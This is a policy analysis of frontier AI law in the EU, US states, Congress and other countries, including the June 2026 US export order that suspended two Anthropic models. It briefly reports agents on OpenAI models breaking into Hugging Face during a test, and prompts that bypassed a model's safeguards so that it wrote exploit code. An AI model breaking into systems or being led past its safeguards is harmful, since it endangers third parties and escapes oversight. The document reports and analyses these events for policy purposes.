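Illinois then took many of its core obligations from both states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*), and they have more or less used it as one.

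California itself drew heavily on what companies were already doing. In SB 53, its legislature found that the major developers have "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice. It also found that their reporting is too uneven to protect the public, so the state must make it mandatory. New York repeated the finding with small changes.

The cuts that legislators made to California's SB 53 are even better evidence. In mid-2025 a committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had removed it by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum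 penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

New York's bill went through much the same process. Its final text omits outside audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original (MultiState). An earlier version would also have banned developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, which was close to the strongest promise companies made in Seoul. CSIS reports that legislators removed the ban. In both states, the remaining requirements are largely things the big developers had already agreed to do.

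Illinois fits this pattern less well because it kept the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill anyway, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that wants one set of rules for the whole country may accept an audit to get it.

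Events may also have changed what legislators could pass. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and even the White House briefly considered reviewing models before release. California and New York had settled their texts before then, and Illinois finished its bill afterwards. This timing is consistent with alarm having made audits easier to pass, though one state is weak evidence. Shared alarm also explains the decision to legislate better than it explains why lawmakers chose such similar duties.

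CSIS describes "coevolution", in which the same people and companies shaped several texts at once, and rejects the Brussels Effect as the main explanation. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, after the veto, chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. CSIS has a reason to play down the EU's part, since it wants a sceptical US administration to accept these rules as home-grown. But one of the two authors, Laura Caroli, advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she has no obvious interest in denying Europe credit.

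The EU could still have had an influence that the drafting history would not reveal. A developer that already prepares a framework for the AI Office has less reason to fight a California bill that also requires one. Bradford's theory makes the stronger prediction that companies that have paid to meet EU rules will lobby for similar rules at home. Developers did support the Illinois bill, but in California, contrary to the theory, industry pressure made the bill's requirements weaker than the EU's.

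The most explicit link to the EU is in a different Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which a state senator introduced that February. It would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements would have counted as meeting that condition. Illinois would thus have relied partly on EU law without copying it. The state enacted SB 315 instead.

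This is a weak de jure effect at best. Who copied whom matters less for safety. Several leading developers are based in California, which would still require them to have a framework if the EU repealed its rules. However, duties modelled on existing practice will not raise standards far above it. The campaign group SaferAI rated companies' risk management from their published frameworks, and the highest score was 34%.

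### Congress and the override of state law

Federal law can displace state AI laws, and the Trump administration wants it to. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December the president signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlining limits on federal funding for states whose laws he considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a general override needs an act of Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

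The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced as a separate bill on 23 July 2026. It began as part of their 269-page draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. These duties are roughly the same as the states', and the outside review is closer to Illinois's version than to California's.

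The package would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general privacy, consumer and civil-rights laws would stand. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In practice, the duties would become federal, and no state could experiment with stricter ones while the override lasted.

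The November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, changed the negotiations over the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

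Illinois could lose its own audit rule under the July version even if the federal review proved weaker, whereas the new version would let the state keep any rule stricter than the federal law.

At the start of December the bill was still in draft. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats would then control both chambers, but without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A federal floor is more likely than it was before the election, but it still needs Republican votes and probably the president's signature.

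### South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China

South Korea comes closest to the American and European pattern. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, requires developers of "high-impact" systems to file a risk review with the science ministry, with fines of up to 30 million won, about €21,000 (CEPA). Whether a system is "high-impact" depends on how people use it. A separate article, much closer to a frontier duty, requires operators of systems trained above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. With fines this small, a large developer would comply mainly to stay on good terms with the government.

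Japan's approach is mostly voluntary, and its 2025 legislation aims to promote innovation. Almada notes that Japan and South Korea avoided the stricter requirements in parts of the AI Act.

Brazil's bill follows the EU more closely than either. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. According to Almada, its drafters took the EU's framework and tried to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. The Senate approved the bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, where industry pressed for weaker rules. The bill is a better example of EU influence than any of the American frontier laws, but it mainly addresses AI's effects on people's rights rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

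China has adopted largely different duties. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services to the public to keep output within state content limits, and some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The government therefore checks models before release, which the EU does not, but mostly for the content they might show the public. Testing for forbidden political content reveals little about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

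### Why so few countries have copied the Act

In a survey that appears to date from 2025, CEPA found that few countries had imitated the EU's AI Act. Peru had two similar AI laws, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and Japan had chosen lighter rules. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but its choice is hardly free because it belongs to the EU's single market without being a member state. CEPA attributes the limited imitation to the Act's complexity, its upfront costs for companies and its timing, since many governments see more benefit than risk in AI.

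The Act's legal form may also make it a poor template. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product-safety law. Such law treats risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) object that this formula suits faulty machines better than violations of rights, which may be impossible to quantify or may build up from many small wrongs.

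The two scholars nonetheless expected the Act to spread. A year later Almada, writing alone, was more sceptical. A country that can legislate on rights directly may well write stricter rules than the EU's, and complying with the AI Act would then not satisfy its law. Many other countries lack the technical and legal expertise to run such a system, and some legislators now avoid following the EU because they want digital sovereignty. He still expected the Act to have some influence, though less than the GDPR.

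This criticism is much weaker against the frontier duties than against the Act as a whole. Casualties from a biological weapon and damage from a cyberattack are the kinds of harm product-safety law was designed to handle, even if nobody can estimate their probabilities well. The chapter on general-purpose models is also short and largely separate from the high-risk rules that make the Act complicated. A parliament could therefore copy Article 55 without the rest, and a survey that looks for copies of the whole Act would miss it.

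Writing before the summer of 2026, CEPA itself suggested that a single notorious AI failure could send governments looking for a ready-made law. That September, 20 countries joined the EU in calling for mandatory testing. This may be an early sign of such a shift, although signing did not oblige any of them to legislate.

A country with no frontier developer may also have good reason to wait. If companies run the EU's tests once and apply the resulting safeguards everywhere, the country's citizens get much of the protection without paying for their own AI Office. But if companies apply those safeguards only in Europe, a country that waits has no protection and no regulator that can require it.

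## Which frontier risks lie beyond a market regulator's reach?

A country that copied Article 55 of the AI Act would also copy its limits. The Act regulates what companies supply in Europe, but a model can do damage before anyone sells it, or when its developer sells nothing there. The Act also excludes military uses and does not limit how fast the industry as a whole advances. A treaty could in principle cover all of these, though some would be hard for it too.

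### Harm before sale

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident, according to Soares, and experts said it illustrated the risks of losing control of advanced systems and of models being used for cyberattacks, both of which policymakers had long identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests. The Hugging Face breach harmed a company other than the developer, and the harm did not depend on any sale.

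Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it to the public. The chapter also cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that in early 2026 developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Pistillo singles out the use of these models for AI research, in which a company has its best model design, train or improve the next one. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system could go badly wrong without ever being released as a product.

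Whether the AI Act covers a model at this stage depends on a few phrases. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models "on the market". For AI systems (a model together with the software and permissions that let it act), but not for models, it adds a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads these passages literally and concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

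The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a broader reading. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and including everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

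The two readings conflict less than they seem to. If a model goes on sale in the EU, the Commission can ask what the provider has done about the model's risks since the main training run began. If the model never goes on sale, there may be no provider in the legal sense, and so nobody with a duty. But a developer may not know when it tests a model whether it will release it, and a regulator that has to wait for the release to find out whether the duties apply will often act too late.

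The European Commission treats an unreleased model as placed on the market if its developer could not supply some product or service to others without using the model internally, or if that internal use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might well qualify, while one used only to sort internal mail would not.

Pistillo finds another route in Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. To make much use of a model, a company's staff need tools, data and permissions around it, and with those it becomes part of an AI system. A company that starts using such a system in the EU arguably puts it into service. Under Recital 97, if the company also made the model, the model then counts as placed on the market. Without this reading, Pistillo points out, the Act would apply to internal systems built on weaker,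 specialised models and exempt those built on the most capable ones.

This result is sensible, but the argument for it relies heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to depart from them. For models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. Pistillo concludes that the question is open.

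A company might also describe its internal system as a research tool. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, a phrase the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats controlled laboratory experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year more leniently than work on products. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave to study how it does so, but not a system that makes the company's next model cheaper to train.

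The analogy is imperfect, because the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale and EU data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. Still, the "sole purpose" condition is hard for a general-purpose model to meet, since a company will nearly always use the model for other things as well.

The table applies these readings to six situations.

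| What the developer does | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Tests a model that it later sells in the EU | Yes, from the start of the main training run, on the Commission's reading |
| Lets staff in the EU work with an unreleased model inside an AI system | Probably, on Pistillo's reading |
| Uses an unreleased model abroad and sends its output to staff in the EU | Arguably, because Article 2 covers systems whose output people use in the EU |
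| Uses an unreleased model abroad and keeps the output there | Probably not, unless the work is essential to a product sold in the EU |
| Trains and uses a model only for scientific experiments | No |
| Tests a model and abandons it before anyone uses it | No, except for tests in real-world conditions |

Whether the EU's duties applied to the Hugging Face break-in depends largely on whether OpenAI was already selling the two models in the EU. If it was, the test was part of the lifecycle of a regulated model. If not, OpenAI could rely on the exclusion for testing. The Commission could reply that the test became a test in real-world conditions when it reached another company's servers, and OpenAI could answer that it never intended one. Virkkunen said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents as the law requires, which suggests that the Commission thinks at least some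 of the duties applied.

Lawmakers could close part of this gap by redrafting their laws. The EU could expressly cover internal use, as California's SB 53 does. Soares reports that US lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk, an ability that would be as useful during a test as after release.

The geographical part of the gap is harder to close. The EU could make safe conduct across the whole company a condition of selling any model in Europe, so that a lab with one product on the European market would have duties for the models it keeps in California. That would claim much more authority over conduct abroad than the present Act does. It would also not bind a developer that chose not to sell in Europe.

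### Developers who do not need the market

The blog post *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* (MathiasKB, January 2022) compares two futures. In one, companies improve AI step by step and depend on sales, so they stay in the European market and follow its rules. In the other, a few companies and governments race for a sudden breakthrough, and the winner takes most of the gains.

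MathiasKB argued that three of Bradford's conditions would fail in the AI race. Europe's market would be too small to matter, because the winner could gain far more than European customers would ever pay. EU institutions would lack the diplomatic tools to influence a contest between outside powers, and member states would block rules that conflicted with their national interests. Companies slowed by EU law would leave or lose to competitors that had left.

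The two futures overlap more than this suggests. A race is expensive, and a developer that pays for its data centres with subscriptions can't easily give up a large market halfway through. The argument is strongest for a developer that believes it is close to a decisive lead, or that isn't funded by customers. MaxRa, a commenter on the post, added that managers and shareholders may themselves come to fear losing control of AI, and might then accept very costly rules, as the nuclear industry has. This is possible, but a company that feared losing control of its own model might fear losing control of a rival's even more.

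State-backed laboratories fit MathiasKB's second future best. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* describes the United States and China competing through industrial policy, with measures from subsidies to export controls, while other countries want national AI companies. A publicly funded laboratory that serves its own government has no European sales to lose. The AI Office would have no product to withdraw and would struggle to collect a fine from an organisation with no assets in Europe.

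The European Commission also allows an ordinary developer to opt out. If a developer excludes distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and has to assess the risks of a model it did not train. Few firms would want that burden, so the rule gives European customers some protection, but it doesn't change what the developer does.

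For the leading American developers, this gap is still mostly hypothetical. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually release their models in Europe without delay, so they evidently want European customers. The Act gives the EU much less leverage over Chinese developers that earn their money at home. The gap would widen quickly if governments began to run frontier projects themselves.

### Models that anyone can copy

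A developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. The AI Act covers such a developer because uploading a model to a public repository from which Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the market. If the model poses systemic risk, a foreign developer that releases it for free still has all the usual duties, including appointing a representative in the EU.

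Open-weight models become hard to regulate after release. If the Commission orders a withdrawal, a website can take the files down, but thousands of people may already have copies. The developer also can't add a safeguard for every user overnight, as it could with a model behind an API, because users can keep the old version and ignore the new one.

They can also modify the model. As a rough test, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards by further training usually takes a tiny fraction of this, so a person who does it would normally owe no duties as a provider.

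The responsibility then stays with the original developer. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that the developer should consider smaller ones. A proper risk assessment before publication would therefore cover what the model could do with its safeguards removed. The Commission also accepts open-source licences that forbid dangerous uses, if the restriction is proportionate, but a licence will not deter someone who is building a weapon.

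Neither a market regulator nor a treaty inspector can recall copies of a model once its weights are published. Any rule on open-weight models therefore has to take effect before publication, and regulation and treaties differ in which developers they can stop at that point. The EU can put pressure on a developer that also sells services in Europe, but it has little influence over one that publishes a model for prestige or on its government's instructions. A dangerous model published by even one such developer would be available everywhere, including in Europe.

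### Military and national security uses

Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. Lawmakers settled this in the final stages of their negotiations, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. *Recital 24*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the military exclusion on the grounds that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law, which is "the more appropriate legal framework". EU lawmakers themselves therefore pointed to international law for military AI, while the substitution argument says one market can do without it.

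The effect on frontier AI depends on where armies get their models. The exclusion covers AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models, so a developer that sells the same model to banks and a defence ministry still answers to the AI Office for testing that model and assessing its risks. The system that the ministry builds around the model is outside the Act. Under Recital 24, a system marketed for civilian purposes also falls outside the Act when used for military ones. The Act may therefore make a model less likely to escape its operators' control, but it cannot limit what an army connects the model to.

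A model that a government builds only for its own armed forces is further out of reach. The AI Office would have no legal basis to ask about it because it never enters the market, and little chance of hearing of it because its existence may well be secret.

The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. Verfassungsblog suggests that a future court ruling could bring it into line with earlier case law, that other laws may still apply, and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. These points matter for agencies in Europe but not for American or Chinese military AI, because no EU court ruling would bring either country's armed forces under the Act.

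Existing treaties do little better. The Council of Europe's convention has similar gaps, so a market regulator gives up nothing that the convention would have secured. Two governments agreed directly with each other to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Armies are unlikely to accept limits from a foreign market regulator, but they have sometimes accepted limits that also bound their opponents.

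### The arithmetic of partial coverage

If one market's rules cover only some developers, they can still lower the total risk, but they can also raise it. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Suppose also that these risks are independent, so that an accident at one developer makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one. (All these numbers are invented.)

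| Case | Risk at each of the three covered developers | Risk at each of the other two | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Rules halve the risk at three | 1% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Work then moves to the other two and doubles their risk | 1% | 4% | 10.6% |
| Rules halve the risk at all five | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |

Covering three of the five developers achieves a bit more than half the benefit of covering all of them. That is a large benefit, and a regulator should not refuse it because two developers are not covered. But if enough work moves to those two, the world ends up slightly worse off than with no rules. In this example, the rules stop helping once the risk at each uncovered developer rises from 2% to about 3.5%.

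The likelihood of customers switching to developers not covered by the EU rules depends on how much those rules affect covered developers' products outside Europe. By assumption, the uncovered developers do not sell in the EU, so European customers cannot switch to them. Customers elsewhere would switch only if covered developers applied burdensome EU rules worldwide and became slower, more expensive or less useful there as well. The Brussels Effect is supposed to make unilateral rules work, but it is therefore also the main thing that could drive business to developers beyond their reach. Restrictions that make a model much less useful could drive away a lot of business, while rules on testing and documentation would drive away little because they are easy to apply worldwide.

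Regulation could also lower the risk at developers it doesn't cover. If the covered developers publish better safety tests, the other two can use them for free. If that lowered the risk at each of those two by a tenth, to 1.8%, the total would fall from 6.8% to 6.4%.

The table's figures also depend on failures being independent, though frontier developers use similar methods and may share the same blind spot. In the extreme case, either all five models would fail in a given year or none would, and the total risk without rules would be only 2%. Halving the risk at three developers would then not reduce the total, because the other two would still fail in the same years as before. The truth presumably lies between independence and this extreme, which makes partial coverage less valuable than the table suggests.

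This way of counting fits harms that a single developer can inflict on everyone, such as a model that escapes control and spreads, or one that enables someone to start a pandemic, but not harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, manipulation or unfair decisions about people. If the covered developers serve 90% of users and halve such a harm, total harm falls by 45%, assuming it was spread evenly across users to begin with. Market regulation is well suited to these harms because Europeans benefit even if nobody else follows. The catastrophic harms are also the ones with the least experience to learn from. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

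### Limits on growth

No duty in the AI Act limits how capable a model may be or how much computing power a developer may use. Crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations triggers duties, but a developer that fulfils them can train a model a hundred times larger. The Code of Practice comes closer to a limit because, as Pistillo notes, signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company makes that judgement for itself, knowing that its competitors may judge differently.

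The same invented numbers show why a developer hesitates to slow down alone. Suppose that slowing down halves a developer's own risk. If one of the five does it, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 8.7%. The whole world benefits, but only that developer loses customers, investors and staff. If the other four rush to take its place and the risk at each rises from 2% to just 2.25%, the gain disappears. If all five slow down, the total risk falls to 4.9% and none falls behind the others. Each developer may therefore prefer that everyone slow down but still expect to lose too much by going first, which is a collective-action problem.

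Countries are in a similar position. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* describes the American action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, as having one clear objective, to prevail over China. A government with that aim will not order its own companies to slow down unless it believes that China is doing the same. Virkkunen sees the same problem from Brussels, and thinks a global slowdown is unrealistic because someone is always willing to speed up.

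A single market such as the EU could try to limit the computing power used in training by refusing entry to any model that exceeded a set amount. Developers would probably respond by selling Europe a smaller model and training larger ones for everyone else. Many already make smaller versions because they are cheaper to run. Europeans would get weaker AI, and developers would keep competing to build larger models. The threat of exclusion would work only if developers needed European revenue to pay for their largest training runs, and if the EU were willing to shut out every company that conducted one, including those whose models European firms depend on.

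The case for a market regulator is better if the labs whose heads called for slower development would each hold back once they could be sure that the others would. In that case the main obstacle is mistrust, which a regulator can reduce by collecting information that competitors would not give one another. (If each would rather race while the others held back, information will not be enough, and they would need penalties for breaking ranks.)

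The AI Office already receives some of that information. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate a model's total training computation before the main run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they should notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. These notices could become a fairly good record of how fast the covered developers are scaling up. But they would not include models that a company never intends to sell in Europe, and a developer that wanted to break a promise to slow down would have a strong reason to keep its largest model out of that market.

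## Can the developers' home government undercut another market's rules?

The AI Office can lose the ability to monitor a frontier model if the developer decides not to sell it in Europe. The developer's home government can make that decision for it. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

### What only a home government can do

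Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the EU's powers over frontier developers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, but the EU has to enforce them from abroad. One state's officials cannot search an office in another country without that country's permission, so Commission investigators would need American permission to search a lab in San Francisco. American investigators can search it with a warrant, and American courts can order its employees to testify. A developer that defies the AI Office risks a fine and the loss of its European sales, while executives who defy an American export order risk prosecution where they live.

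A home government can also restrict what leaves the country through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It can protect its companies from foreign regulators by threatening tariffs, which no company can do for itself.

The developers' home government could weaken the EU's rules through export orders, which stop developers from selling abroad, or through trade threats, which may help them sell on easier terms.

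### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities in response and, in one case, wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

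At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

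Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic had also reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order, and said other available models could do what the report described. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Those were Anthropic's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Whatever the motive, European customers lost access to the models because of a dispute that did not involve EU law.

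### A weak legal basis that worked anyway

Lawyers could examine the order because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations allow it to inform a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

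The second provision is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The department had also never treated access to an AI model as an export. Its export bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau lacked that power.

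Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access gives away something of the model. It does, because a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version a computer runs, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version. By analogy, the mere possibility of distillation should not make access an export.

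An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A court might well have agreed, but Anthropic had complied within hours of the letter, and the department lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit. A government can stop a product for a few weeks without a strong legal case if the company would rather negotiate than face prosecution.

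The department also did not need to persuade the rest of the government. Its export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). By comparison, the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine.

### How the models came back

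On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for "certain trusted partners", including their foreign staff. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts its absence at 18 days.

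In return, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned with the filter in place, so programmers in Paris and Nairobi now work under a safeguard that American officials had pressed for. Supporters of the AI Act hope for this kind of de facto effect, and American officials achieved it in under three weeks without a law on AI safety. The filter may not have made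 the world safer, though, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do the same things.

### How Europe reacted

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). A day later, Virkkunen said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. It also describes the EU negotiating for access with the White House instead of with Anthropic.

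Von der Leyen took a softer line at the G7 lunch on 17 June. Reuters reported that she praised American efforts to make AI companies introduce powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest that Europeans could use the best ones. She also asked for independent bodies to evaluate models before release. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, was blunter, saying that Europe could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off access, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

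The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a particular interest in Mythos because a model that finds vulnerabilities helps whoever has to repair them. Anthropic had offered ENISA access shortly before the order, according to AFP's *Anthropic offers EU access to AI model Mythos* (2026). The Next Web lists ENISA among the users that lost access on 12 June, but this is probably wrong, because the Commission said on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of release.

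The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the AI Act's enforcement powers had come into effect in between. In the spring, Regnier had told reporters that the Commission would use those powers to get access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP. Washington had also lifted its controls, so either change could explain why the agency finally got the model.

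### Leverage needs a willing seller

The June order exposed an assumption in the substitution argument, that developers are free to sell in Europe and want to. Market access gives the EU leverage only while both are true. A market regulator's strongest threat is exclusion, and that threat has no force if the developer's own government has already forbidden the sale.

A partial ban could be more awkward for the AI Office than a total one, since a model that Europeans cannot use poses fewer risks to them, though it can still cause harm from elsewhere. Virkkunen said that from August 2026 the Commission's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would be mandatory, according to Agence Europe. If Washington let a developer sell a model in Europe but required a licence before any foreign official could examine its source code, the developer could not obey both Washington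 and the Commission. It would probably obey Washington, which can prosecute its executives, and the Commission would have to choose between accepting less evidence and taking the model away from European businesses.

Nothing like this has happened. The June order came before the AI Office could compel access, and Lutnick did not aim it at European regulation. But Mayer Brown warns that the department's reasoning, if read broadly, could cover many other cloud services, including work on AI infrastructure by a company's foreign employees.

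The choice would be painful because Europe has few substitutes. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. According to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, Europe's main frontier contender, Mistral, was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of €20 billion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, roughly forty times as much.

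In an action plan of 7 July, the Commission acknowledged that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU, and that non-transparent processes often determine who can use them. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, take this as an admission that making rules for a technology is different from controlling it. Politicians across Europe called for home-grown models, and Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, wrote in October that the shutoff was increasing demand for them.

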